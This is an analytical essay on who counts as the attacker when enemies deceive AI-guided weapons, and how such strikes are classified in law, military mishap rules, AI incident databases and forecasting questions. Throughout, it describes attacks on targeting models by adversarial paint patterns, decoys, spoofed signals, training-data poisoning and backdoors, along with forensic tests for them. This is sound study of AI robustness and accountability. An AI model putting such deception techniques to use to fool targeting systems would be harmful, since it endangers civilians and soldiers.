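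Governments disagree more about false negatives, which may stop a weapon from working without damaging anything. Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage as an attack. France, Germany, Japan, several other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accept that disabling something can be enough. On this wider view, a pattern that blinded an air defence system might be an attack on that system.

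The main weakness of Kwik's test is that it could class a lot of ordinary defence as an attack. He treats smoke against laser-guided bombs as a form of random drop, and notes that a blinded bomb may land in a populated area. In his shorter article, he gives a smokescreen as an example of a defensive measure that is not an attack, but his table seems to make it one in a city, where a stray bomb will probably hit somebody.

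Inflatable launchers used as decoys raise a similar difficulty. Kwik limits his framework to deceptions that exploit AI, partly because nobody can anticipate them, but a good decoy is also hard to detect. If a deceiver places one beside a busy road, harm to passing drivers is foreseeable whether a person or an AI detector picks the target. It is hard to see why the deceiver should count as an attacker only when the detector is fooled.

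### Boothby's "parry" and the replies to Kwik

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, would leave more room for self-defence. He calls it a "parry" when a defender turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. The defender is not using the enemy's munition as its own weapon, so the side that fired remains the attacker.

Boothby and Kwik disagree about when a deceiver counts as the attacker. Boothby asks whether the deceiver wanted to direct the violence at a particular target, while Kwik asks whether the deceiver could foresee the harm. A deceiver who makes a missile miss, knowing that there are houses all around, is therefore parrying according to Boothby but attacking according to Kwik.

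Boothby replied in August 2026 in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, published in Articles of War, and called his remarks preliminary. He welcomed Kwik's newly funded research project on the subject but still thought it difficult to describe mere deflection as an attack. He accepted that there is a strong case for calling a defender the attacker if it takes complete control of the weapon and uses it to cause harm. He expected it to be hard to tell the attacker from the victim in cases between these two.

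Nijs sides with Kwik. In his example, Beta sends GPS-guided drones against Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams their navigation, and one hits an apartment building. Nijs argues that the jamming is an attack because Alpha can expect drones to crash and cause damage, even though it cannot control where they fall.

Alpha has not necessarily broken the law. It targeted the drones, which are military objects, and the deaths in the building are incidental harm. But Alpha had to weigh that harm against the advantage of stopping the drones. In a crowded city, it also had to consider whether guns, missiles or lasers would be feasible and put fewer people at risk.

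Nijs also concludes that if the jamming is Alpha's attack, Beta doesn't have to count the civilian deaths the jamming may cause when deciding whether its own strike is proportionate. The same reasoning would let the owner of the sentry guns leave out deaths caused by the deceiver's bags. Giving the deceiver extra duties could therefore make the deployer less cautious, even though Kwik's test is meant to protect civilians.

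Kwik's test still fits the accepted definition of an attack better than Boothby's. The definition covers acts of defence, and states already consider foreseeable effects in cyber operations. Boothby's approach is closer to how people usually think about electronic defence, but it is too lenient on a defender who knows where the missile is likely to land.

### Three versions of the market case

Legal views on who counts as the attacker differ only when the deceiver's purpose is unclear. In the table, "ruse" refers to the traditional view that whoever deployed the weapon remains the attacker, even if the deceiver has broken other rules.

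| What the deceiver does | Ruse | Oslo Manual | Kwik | Boothby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands the bags to shoppers so that the guns will shoot them | Deployer | Deceiver | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| Leaves the bags beside a road near the market to draw fire away from its troops, without caring who picks them up | Deployer | Deployer, unless the deceiver intends indiscriminate fire | Deceiver, if the harm is foreseeable | Probably the deployer |
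| Poisons the guns' training data months earlier, without knowing where the guns will stand | Deployer | Deployer | Probably the deployer | Probably the deployer |

The bags left by the road are the hard case. The deceiver can say it only wanted the guns to waste ammunition, but anyone who leaves free bags near a busy market can expect people to carry them, so Kwik's answer seems right here. The excuse would be more convincing if the deceiver had left the bags in an empty field and a child had later carried one into town.

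None of these columns accounts for who controls the market. Article 49 requires an attack to be violence "against the adversary". In another CCDCOE case, State B slightly redirects an incoming missile towards a neighbourhood on its own territory so it can accuse State A of a war crime. CCDCOE concludes that State B has not carried out an "attack", because it directed the missile at something under its own control.

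State B is still responsible, because deliberately killing its own people clearly violates their right to life under human rights law. But a deceiver that hands out bags in a town it controls might not be an attacker in the technical sense, even if it wants the shoppers dead. In the example, the deployer occupies the town, so the argument for calling the deceiver an attacker is stronger.

Sending a missile back to the side that fired it is a simpler case. Van Benthem (2021), in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*, argues that this is an attack. CCDCOE agrees, and adds that a state may not redirect a missile into an enemy neighbourhood to save its own civilians. The duty to protect them covers only feasible measures, which don't include unlawful attacks.

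### British false reports about the V-weapons

Britain faced a similar choice after Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944. The guidance system was inaccurate, so German engineers needed to know where the bombs landed to correct the aim. *London under attack* (Burri, 2016) explains that Britain censored its press and that German aircraft could not fly reconnaissance over the city. The engineers therefore asked their spies in London for the times and places of impact, but many of these spies were double agents working for Britain.

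The bombs flew in from the south and south-east, so if the agents reported that the bombs were landing too far north, the engineers would shorten the range and more would fall on south London instead of the centre. Burri's later article, *Why moral theorizing needs real cases* (2020), says that this would probably have saved many people in central London while causing a smaller number of additional deaths in parts of the south. The officials in charge of deception favoured the plan, while ministers in the War Cabinet opposed it. Burri argues that the ministers had moral reasons for their doubts.

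It is uncertain how far the false reports moved the V-1s, since many were already falling short. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran the double agents, later credited similar reports with moving the average impact point of V-2 rockets about two miles east each week in early 1945.

Kwik lists the British reports as an agnostic false positive, because Britain presumably wanted to protect the real targets, not to destroy English homes. The label fits poorly because the deception officers could predict which districts would be hit, so they were much closer to choosing a target than someone who merely jams a signal. Under the Oslo Manual, knowingly directing the bombs at south London might be enough to shift responsibility to Britain.

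Yet the people there were British, so on CCDCOE's reading the deception was not an attack "against the adversary". Germany also remained responsible for bombing a city to terrorise its inhabitants. Additional Protocol I did not exist in 1944, so none of this is a judgment on what British officials did. The case shows that a deceiver can foresee and cause civilian deaths while expecting to save lives overall. Under Kwik's test, such a deceiver would have to compare the deaths with the military advantage, but that comparison was not designed for a government choosing which of its own citizens to put at risk.

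### Perfidy when only a machine is deceived

Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that confidence. The standard example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* notes disagreement about whether capture by perfidy also violates the customary rule, which binds even states outside the treaty.

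The market bags are not perfidious, because they make protected people look like fighters. Perfidy becomes an issue when fighters make a machine treat them as protected. Kwik's example is enemy soldiers wearing sunglasses that make a weapon label them as Red Cross staff. If the soldiers then walk up to the deployer's troops and shoot them, the software has been deceived, but perhaps no person believed they were from the Red Cross.

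The Tallinn Manual 2.0, on cyber warfare, describes a similar case that divided its experts. An attacker sends a commander's pacemaker harmful code disguised as a message from a medical source. Most of the experts thought this was perfidy. A minority thought that only a human being can have the confidence that perfidy betrays, and Price agrees with them.

In 2024 Kwik also preferred the view that machines cannot be fooled, because they only execute their programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator cancelled a strike after seeing the false label. He distinguished a deceiver who deliberately makes the software assign a protected label from one who knows only that a pattern stops the weapon from firing and may never find out what label the software gave.

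By June 2026, Kwik had joined two other lawyers, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei, in arguing for a broader rule. Their *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026) describes a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. An AI surveillance system labels the convoy as medical, and another system holds its fire. The convoy then launches armed drones that kill the defenders.

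White, Kwik and Velenczei say that the defenders' software relied on the signal in the legally relevant sense, because it held fire to comply with the law. They would call this perfidy if the deceiver imitates a protected signal or status, aims the deception at the enemy's system, causes that system to hold back, and exploits its restraint to harm people. They still require bad faith from the people who designed or used the deceiving system.

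Their best argument is that the more reliably a military's software avoids targeting medical convoys, the easier it is for an enemy to exploit. If the law allowed this, armed forces would have a reason to make their systems ignore medical signals, putting real ambulances at greater risk. That is a good reason to prefer the broader rule, but the treaty's wording, leading an adversary "to believe" something, is an awkward description of what happens in a classifier.

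The broader rule is also harder to apply to an adversarial pattern than to a false medical code, because the code has a public meaning and the pattern may look like noise. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat both as perfidy if the deceiver deliberately made the software classify a target as protected. A pattern that only hides soldiers from the software is closer to camouflage.

A deceiver could also make the software falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of an arms depot, so that the deployer cancels a strike to avoid harming them. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, since the deceiver has put no real civilian in danger. He accepts that lawyers could argue the opposite.

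### What the deployer still has to do

Even if the deceiver is the attacker, the deployer still has duties to civilians. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations. A deployer who knows that an enemy has handed out the bags can't leave the guns running and blame the enemy for the deaths.

The deployer's duties begin with a legal review of any new weapon. Boothby thinks the duty of constant care implies doing everything feasible to protect weapons against known kinds of interference. Nijs gives backup navigation as an example, and says armed forces should keep checking for interference during use, including when they assess the damage after a strike. In 2019, the UN talks on autonomous weapons adopted a principle that states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or acquire such weapons.

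Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to deceptions it could foresee and identify. A deployer who buys a model trained on unchecked data has a weak defence if someone has poisoned that data, while one who guards its data carefully but misses a sophisticated backdoor has a much better defence.

In the market case, the deployer may have had no reason before the first shooting to expect that the software would mistake a bag for a rifle. Once the guns have killed several shoppers carrying the same bag, the deployer has good reason to switch them off. If the guns kill more people the next morning, the deployer will find it much harder to claim that it could not have known, even if the deceiver is legally the attacker in both shootings.

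These duties become less clear when AI only gives advice. A deceived decision-support tool may recommend a strike on a bus, but a person must approve the strike. In his shorter article, Kwik asks whether the operator reasonably trusted the advice and whether the deceiver could foresee that trust, but he leaves both questions open.

No government appears to have said publicly which side is the attacker when an adversarial pattern makes a weapon fire. The ICRC has published legal views on autonomous weapons and on AI that informs targeting decisions, but it does not appear to have chosen between Kwik's and Boothby's answers. A manual on international law and AI in warfare, planned for 2025 to 2027, may offer some guidance. Kwik's author profile on Völkerrechtsblog lists him as a member of the drafting team.

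### Honest mistakes

A strike on a civilian does not always violate the law of armed conflict. According to Nijs, lawyers generally judge an attack by what the attacker knew and did beforehand, although some scholars disagree when the rule in question is the ban on targeting civilians. A commander who did everything feasible to identify a target and honestly believed it was military may have broken no rule, even if the target was in fact a civilian bus.

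An honest belief that a target is military does not excuse an attacker from checking it properly. In one of CCDCOE's cases, a state fires at a civilian neighbourhood because of bad intelligence, although it had equipment that should have shown the error. That state may have broken its duty to verify the target. A breach is less certain if an enemy then diverts the missile and causes the harm itself, because some lawyers think careless targeting breaks the rule only if it leads to harm.

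Automatic guns make the idea of an honest mistake harder to apply. Nobody looked at the shopper and believed she had a rifle. The commander believed only that the guns were reliable enough to use in that town. Whether the mistake was excusable therefore depends on how the deployer tested the guns, where it placed them and whether someone who could stop them was watching.

### State responsibility and the drones that hit Latvia

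A state can be responsible for a deception even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* explains the general test. The act must be attributable to the state, as the acts of its armed forces are, and must break an obligation it owes another state. Intent matters only if the rule that was broken requires it.

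In a real example from 7 May 2026, three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage site about 40 kilometres from the border, damaging empty tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted Ukrainian drones from targets in Russia. Other Ukrainian drones had entered the Baltic states in March, and one hit the chimney of an Estonian power station.

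Most reports suggest that Russia sent false navigation signals. Just Security also considers that Russia may have only jammed the drones, and that their onboard AI then mistook the Latvian oil site for a similar one in Russia. In that case, Ukraine's software would have chosen the wrong target.

Just Security argues that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty in either case, because the rule on sovereignty does not require intent and the drones would not have crossed the border without Russia's interference. In its view, an unlawful use of force against Latvia requires some purpose, or at least conscious disregard of a foreseeable result. The article also argues that Russia probably violated the law of neutrality, since the incidents in March should have warned it of the danger.

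This reasoning, like Kwik's, gives weight to what the deceiver could foresee, but it concerns Latvia's rights as a state outside the war, not whether Russia or Ukraine was the attacker under Article 49. Russia's responsibility also doesn't automatically clear Ukraine, which might have its own duties if it knew its drones were likely to stray.

A state that responds to such an incident can also retaliate against the wrong country. CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* considers whether this mistake reduces the state's responsibility if the real culprit planted misleading evidence. The UN's International Law Commission holds that a state taking peaceful countermeasures does so at its own risk if its assessment turns out to be wrong.

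Latvia made its formal protest to Russia, which is some evidence, though not strong, that a government will hold the deceiver responsible for a diverted weapon. The drones had arrived from Russian territory, and Ukraine did not announce the results of its investigation until three days after the incident, so Latvia may not have been choosing between the deceiver and the deployer.

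## Accident or enemy action in official categories and AI incident records

After a deceived weapon hits the wrong target, people outside the courts also have to decide how to classify the event. Military safety officers want to prevent another one, database editors want a full list of harm from AI, and forecasters need to settle a question as yes or no. They label the event differently because their purposes differ, regardless of who was legally the attacker.

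Five invented cases show how much the labels can vary. In each, American forces operate the AI.

- Dummy: a drone destroys a dummy missile launcher in an empty field, and nobody is hurt.
- Marked bus: an enemy paints an adversarial pattern on a civilian bus, and a drone mistakes it for a launcher and kills 30 people.
- Airliner: an enemy sends a false military transponder signal, air defence software links it to an airliner, and a missile kills 150 people.
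- Poisoned data: an enemy has tampered with a drone's training data, and the drone kills five American soldiers.
- Unmarked bus: a drone mistakes a bus for a launcher and kills 30 people, but nobody has deceived it.

### Mishaps and "direct action of an enemy"

Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019), sets out the US military's general rules on accidents. It defines a mishap as "an unplanned event or series of events" that causes certain kinds of harm, including injury to outsiders "caused by DoD activities". Staff first check whether the event caused death, injury, illness or property damage, and whether anyone intended that outcome. If the harm was unintended, they check the event against 21 exemptions, and if one applies, "no further action is required".

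One exemption covers damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy", but the instruction does not define "direct". An enemy missile that hits an American tank is clearly direct action. In the marked bus case, the enemy only painted the bus, and an American drone destroyed it. The narrow reading, which still counts this as a mishap, seems better because the same exemption does not cover "suspected cases of friendly fire". That suggests the department wanted to investigate its own mistakes even in battle. But an officer who preferred to blame the enemy could defend the wider reading, which would exempt the strike.

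The exemption also covers manoeuvres in response to "a perceived hostile threat". Suppose an AI warning system reports a missile that does not exist, and a pilot crashes while trying to dodge it. Under this wording the crash is exempt, so it would be missing from the mishap figures even though no enemy did anything.

Another exemption covers sabotage, and it makes no exception for friendly fire. Poisoning a model's training data is sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word, so this exemption would exclude the poisoned data case, which the other keeps in the system as friendly fire. The instruction doesn't specify which prevails. Investigators must also suspend a safety investigation if they find evidence that a crime caused the mishap, and the official who convened it then decides whether it continues. An investigation could therefore stop soon after finding the tampering that the engineers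 would need to understand.

The definition of a mishap is broad enough to cover the civilian deaths in the two bus cases, but the Pentagon has a separate instruction on civilian harm in military operations, Instruction 3000.17 of 2023, with its own assessments. Officers may well record those deaths under that instruction and never count them as mishaps. The dummy case is at most a near miss, since nobody was hurt and the munition was meant to explode. Near misses include events that could easily have led to "an undesired loss of resources".

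The military may still keep a record of an event that is exempt from the mishap rules. Aviation safety rules from the U.S. Navy (2009) included a separate form called the "Direct Enemy Action Mishap Report", so the Navy was willing to call one event both enemy action and a mishap.

### Friendly fire becomes "incorrect targeting"

Under Instruction 6055.07, friendly fire occurs when American or friendly forces, while fighting an enemy or firing at what they think is one, "mistakenly or accidentally" kill or wound people on their own side. Those people include soldiers, officials, contractors and aid workers who accompany American forces. Damage to friendly military property also counts. The cause of the mistake does not matter, so the poisoned data case qualifies. The buses and the airliner do not, because the people aboard were not accompanying American forces.

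Friendly fire leads to two investigations, which different people must carry out. The safety investigation is meant to "prevent mishaps", while the legal one gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. Units must also report the event and its causes within 48 hours, which is far too little time to find a few hundred poisoned pictures in a training set. The instruction assigned Joint Forces Command to keep a database of causes. The Pentagon closed that command in August 2011, two months after issuing the instruction, but the 2019 amendment still names it. The Joint Staff took over many of the command's functions, so the database may survive there.

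On 6 December 2026, two days after the loss of the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". CENTCOM used the new term in its statement on the loss that day. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes that statement as the military's first public explanation of the loss.

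Parnell wrote that "there is nothing 'friendly' about so-called friendly fire," in a post that Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted* (2026) quotes. Political Wire's *Trump Approves Ban on ‘Friendly Fire’ Term* (2026), citing Mediaite, reports that he also thought the old term failed to reflect how "chaotic" such events are, and that the change in terminology took effect immediately. Amy McGrath, a retired fighter pilot, accused the Pentagon of trying to "whitewash what happened," according to Raw Story's *'Trying to whitewash what happened'* (2026).

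*Pentagon Replaces Friendly Fire With Incorrect Targeting* (Williams, 2026) reports that Parnell said the Pentagon had consulted President Trump on the decision, and that he announced no changes to targeting procedures, training, safety protocols or accountability. The definition in Instruction 6055.07 therefore presumably still applies under the new name.

The new phrase, "incorrect targeting", describes what went wrong, however, while "friendly fire" identifies who was hit. Read literally, the new phrase would cover both buses and the airliner, although Parnell applied it only to American or allied forces engaging their own side. It also fits some friendly fire badly. For example, nobody had targeted the Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot interceptor hit in 2003. In the poisoned data case, the crew might follow every procedure and still have "incorrect targeting" on the record, which sounds like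 their mistake. Researchers who compare losses before and after December 2026 will have to search for both terms.

### The OECD's definition of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary for harm from AI. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out four main terms:

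- An AI incident is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.
- A serious AI incident involves death or comparably serious harm.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may exceed its capacity to cope. There is no minimum number of deaths.
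- An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses.

Deception does not change how an event is classified under these definitions. The marked and unmarked bus cases are both serious incidents because the use of an AI system led to deaths in each. The airliner and poisoned-data cases are also serious incidents. The dummy case is a hazard, or an ordinary incident if the dummy counts as harmed property. "Use" includes intentional misuse, so an event would still qualify if the deceiver had bad intentions.

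Read literally, the definition also covers weapons that work properly. If an AI-guided drone kills the soldier its operator chose, the use of an AI system has led to a death, which counts as a serious AI incident. A list compiled this way would mix wartime mistakes with thousands of intended killings. Perset and Aranda leave governments free to narrow the scope. The European Union has done so in its AI Act, which defines a serious incident much as the OECD does but does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

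The OECD's later work covers how to report and count AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* draws on the OECD's public monitor, which collects news reports. The monitor will therefore not include a classified failure, or a strike on a bus if reporters never learn that AI chose the target.

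### The AI Incident Database and CSET

The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". Two of its developers, Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, advised on the OECD's definitions, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute, where both worked.

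The words "alleged" and "implicated" let editors list an event without deciding whether the AI or an enemy caused it, so all four deadly cases would qualify once someone had publicly blamed the AI. The database even includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983, although that warning system was nothing like a modern trained model. Such broad criteria are sensible for a list that researchers will sort later, but they mean that the number of entries doesn't measure how often AI has failed.

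In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divided AI failures by how they happen. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot properly monitor or control the system.

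An adversarial pattern is a clear example of an unusual input, and a companion CSET paper by Tim Rudner and Toner discusses such attacks under robustness. The marked bus therefore counts as a robustness failure, even though an enemy painted it. The dummy is harder to classify, because if it looks exactly like a launcher to the sensor, the input isn't unusual and the detector has worked as trained.

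A later CSET framework, from Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), requires a harmed person or thing and a harm "directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour. The four deadly cases seem to meet this test. The link is weakest for the airliner, where a crew may have based its decision on the transponder signal itself rather than the software's label.

CSET's researchers also coded entries in the AI Incident Database. An early version of their scheme recorded the type of failure separately from whether the event was accidental, deliberate or unclear, so a coder could enter the marked bus as both a robustness failure and a deliberate event. A later version recorded whether a system was designed to do harm and, if so, whether it did the intended harm. This is useful for weapons, but a single entry for intent is not enough here because the strike was deliberate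 on the deceiver's part and accidental on the deployer's.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed another division of AI risks in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 Lawfare article. People had usually sorted the risks into accidents, in which an AI system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and they added structural risk, which concerns how AI changes the incentives and pressures that people act under.

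The marked bus doesn't fit neatly into the older categories. It is an accident for the deployer, because its drone did something nobody on its side wanted. It may also be misuse, depending on whether tricking someone else's AI counts as using it. The deceiver did not operate the drone, but probably used a model to compute the pattern.

A structural account would start with the jamming. It cut the drone's radio link, so the deployer let the drone finish attacks alone, which gave the enemy a reason to deceive the drone's detector. This explains the strike without classifying it as accident or misuse. But this kind of account would fit all five cases, so it is more useful for prevention than for sorting events in a database.

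### How forecasters define an AI disaster

Forecasting websites define a first AI disaster by a deadline and a minimum amount of harm. Metaculus has two questions on whether an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" will happen before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In about October 2025, forecasters put the probability of the first at 80% and the second at 40%.

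The criteria are stricter than the titles suggest, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of such questions on the website LessWrong. The AI has to behave unexpectedly. An event does not count if a person ordered the AI to cause it, or if it resulted from human negligence, such as poor monitoring. Neither exclusion clearly covers an enemy who tricks the AI. The airliner case might count, because it involves more than 100 deaths and the deceiver gave the software no orders, but it might be excluded as negligence if the crew should have checked the signal.

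The most useful criterion comes from Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a play-money prediction market. It counts an unintended strike by AI-led military hardware if the strike "wouldn't have happened if [it] was directed manually". A strike caused by a pattern that fools only the model would therefore count, but a strike on a dummy good enough to fool a person would not. The question also excludes simple, narrow-purpose models, which could rule out a detector that only finds vehicles in pictures.

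Manifold values each death at $10 million for this question. The 30 deaths on either bus come to $300 million, well below the threshold, while the airliner's 150 deaths come to $1.5 billion.

Other questions on the site treat war and blame in quite different ways:

- Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* counts accidental and deliberate deaths, and it names weapons as an example. An official report or a major news outlet must identify the AI as a primary cause.
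- Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool, and gives war as an example.
- Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* suggests identifying the primary cause by who is legally or morally at fault. Forecasters would first have to settle the dispute between Kwik and Boothby.
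- Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* did not count autonomous military equipment "killing its intended target", which is the exception missing from the OECD's definition.

Database editors can also influence how forecasting questions are settled. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* includes official incident databases among its sources for settling the question, so an editor's decision to list an event could help decide the outcome.

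The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 70%. Respondents most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The institute's summary gives no rule for counting cases in which an enemy deceives a weapon, so respondents may have had different events in mind.

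Whether a question counts accidents caused by deception can change a forecast considerably. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a large AI accident without deception by some date, and an independent 20% chance to one caused by deception. Their forecast should be 40% if the question counts only the first kind, but 52% if it counts both, because the chance that neither happens is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.

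### The five cases under each scheme

The table ignores minimum numbers of deaths and amounts of damage, so that it shows only how each scheme treats the cause.

| Scheme | Dummy | Marked bus | Airliner | Poisoned data | Unmarked bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mishap rules | At most a near miss | Mishap, unless painting is "direct action" | Mishap, unless signalling is "direct action" | Friendly fire, but sabotage is exempt | Mishap on the wording |
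| Friendly fire, now "incorrect targeting" | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| OECD | Hazard, or incident if the dummy is property | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| AI Incident Database | Only as a near harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CSET failure types | Doubtful | Robustness | Doubtful | Robustness or specification | Probably robustness |
| CSET harm framework | No clear harm | Yes | Yes, if the software's label led to the shot | Yes | Yes |
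| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident or misuse | Accident or misuse | Accident or misuse | Accident or misuse | Accident |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, unless someone was negligent |
| Manifold, $1 billion | No, if a person would be fooled too | Yes, if the model is advanced enough | Depends on what a crew would have done | Yes, if the model is advanced enough | Yes, if the model is advanced enough |
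| Manifold, AI blamed for deaths | No | Yes, if AI is a primary cause | Yes, if AI is a primary cause | Yes, if AI is a primary cause | Yes, if AI is a primary cause |
| Manifold, rogue AI | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Manifold, who is at fault | No | Not if the deceiver is | Not if the deceiver is | Not if the deceiver is | Possibly |

The two bus cases show the effect of deception most clearly because they differ in nothing else. The OECD and the AI Incident Database record both the same way, but they may be classified differently under the mishap rules and several of the forecasting questions.

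### Whether a deceived weapon is an AI failure

The argument for counting such events as AI failures is that the weakness was in the model, since a person would have recognized the marked bus as a bus. The deployer's engineers can study the error and perhaps fix it, but they are less likely to do so if it is recorded as enemy action. Weapons are also normally used against opponents, and Directive 3000.09 already lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure. If a record left out failures caused by deception, a detector that failed under every attack would look as reliable as one that resisted them all.

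By comparison, when thieves break into a bank through a flaw in its software, the police record a crime and the bank's engineers record a security flaw, which is no less real because thieves exploited it.

The case against recording these strikes as AI failures is that an enemy caused them and may have chosen their time, place and victims. The number of failures would then depend partly on how hard the enemy tried. Suppose identical drones make two wrong strikes a year on a quiet front and 20 on an active one, where enemy patterns cause 18 of them. Someone who saw only the totals would think the drones on the active front were ten times worse. The remedies also differ, because retraining a model does not deter the people who paint the patterns on buses. And a deceiver who wants the deployer's weapons to look unsafe would benefit if every successful deception were recorded as an AI failure.

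Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to, because one event can have two necessary causes. It helps to consider separately whether the strike would have happened without the deception, and whether it would have happened if a competent person had done the AI's job with the same sensor data and the same amount of time.

The drone would have left the marked bus alone if the pattern had not been there, and so would a person identifying targets, so the strike was both an enemy act and an AI failure. The poisoned data case is probably both too, if a person would have recognised the soldiers. The dummy would have fooled a person as well, so that case is an enemy success but hardly a failure of AI in particular. The strike on the unmarked bus was only an AI failure.

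The airliner is the difficult case, because trained crews have made a similar mistake without AI. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. An operator had linked the airliner to a military transponder code that probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Nobody had sent the code to deceive the ship. If a crew without AI would also have believed the false signal in the invented case, the AI made little difference.

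A good record would therefore have separate fields for what failed, whether the deployer intended the result, and whether an enemy did. The most sensible rule for a list of AI disasters is to include an event if the AI's error was necessary for the harm, and to mark it if an enemy's deception was necessary too. Readers who care only about unprovoked failures can then leave out the marked events.

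Suppose a year has ten wrong strikes, of which three are like the marked bus, four like the dummy and three like the unmarked bus. A list that excludes all enemy action has three entries, a list that follows this rule has six, and a list of every wrong strike involving AI has ten. The choice of rule can also change which disaster is listed first. If an enemy's pattern led a drone to destroy a crowded ferry in 2027, and another drone made the same mistake without enemy action in 2029, the list that excludes enemy action would start with the 2029 strike and the other two with the 2027 strike.

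## Finding out afterwards whether deception caused the shot

A record can mark a strike as the result of deception only if somebody has established that deception caused it. An investigator has to show three things:

- A deceptive object or signal was present, or someone had tampered with the training data.
- It changed the model's output.
- Without that change, nobody would have fired.

In the marked bus example, a drone mistook the bus for a missile launcher. Paint on the wreck shows only that the pattern was there. To find out whether it changed the output, investigators can run the same model on the same images with the paint edited out. If the threshold was 0.70 and the bus scores 0.91 with the paint and 0.12 without it, the paint raised the score above the threshold. Investigators should also test a random pattern of the same size, because random patterns produced much of the effect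 in Woo and Lee's digital tests. If the random pattern scores 0.85, many other unusual paint jobs could also have got the bus hit, and the high score is no longer good evidence that someone computed this pattern to fool the model.

Deception can change the AI's label for a target without changing the decision to fire. For example, the commander may already have ordered a strike on every vehicle in a car park, including a bus, because of an intercepted radio message. To check this, investigators need the order, the time of approval and a copy of what was on the operator's screen. Asking the operator later is a poor substitute, because by then the operator knows that the bus was full of people and may remember the decision differently.

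If a replay is impossible, investigators can compare strike rates. If drones fire on a share r₁ of marked vehicles and a share r₀ of similar unmarked ones, the chance that the marking caused a given strike on a marked vehicle is (r₁ − r₀)/r₁. With 10 strikes per 1,000 marked vehicles and 2 per 1,000 unmarked ones, this chance is 80%. The formula is valid if the two groups differ only in the marking and a marking never prevents a strike. An 80% chance might be enough for a database editor who wants the most likely cause, but not for a criminal court.

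### What evidence survives

A munition that explodes usually destroys its own computer, so its last images and scores survive only if it sent them by radio first. The jamming that leads deployers to let a drone finish an attack alone also stops it from sending those records. Shots that software decides on without a person may therefore leave the least evidence.

**Decoys** leave the best physical evidence. Plywood, an electric heater or a Luneburg lens in the debris is hard to explain any other way. But the debris normally lies on the deceiver's side of the front, where the deceiver can remove it, and a warhead may leave little of an inflatable tank. The deployer then has only pictures from above. A "launcher" that burned without any sign of fuel or ammunition may have been a dummy, though a real launcher can be empty. If the surveillance video survives, investigators can run the model on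 it and show it to trained people who don't know the outcome. This also tests whether people would have made the same mistake as the AI.

Adversarial patterns often burn with the vehicle, so the original images are the most important evidence. A compressed copy may have lost the fine detail that fooled the model, and some systems keep only a label and a small cropped picture. To rerun the images through the model, investigators also need the exact version used in the strike, with its weights, threshold and the code that resized the images. If engineers have since updated the model and kept no copy of the old version, the rerun tests a different model.

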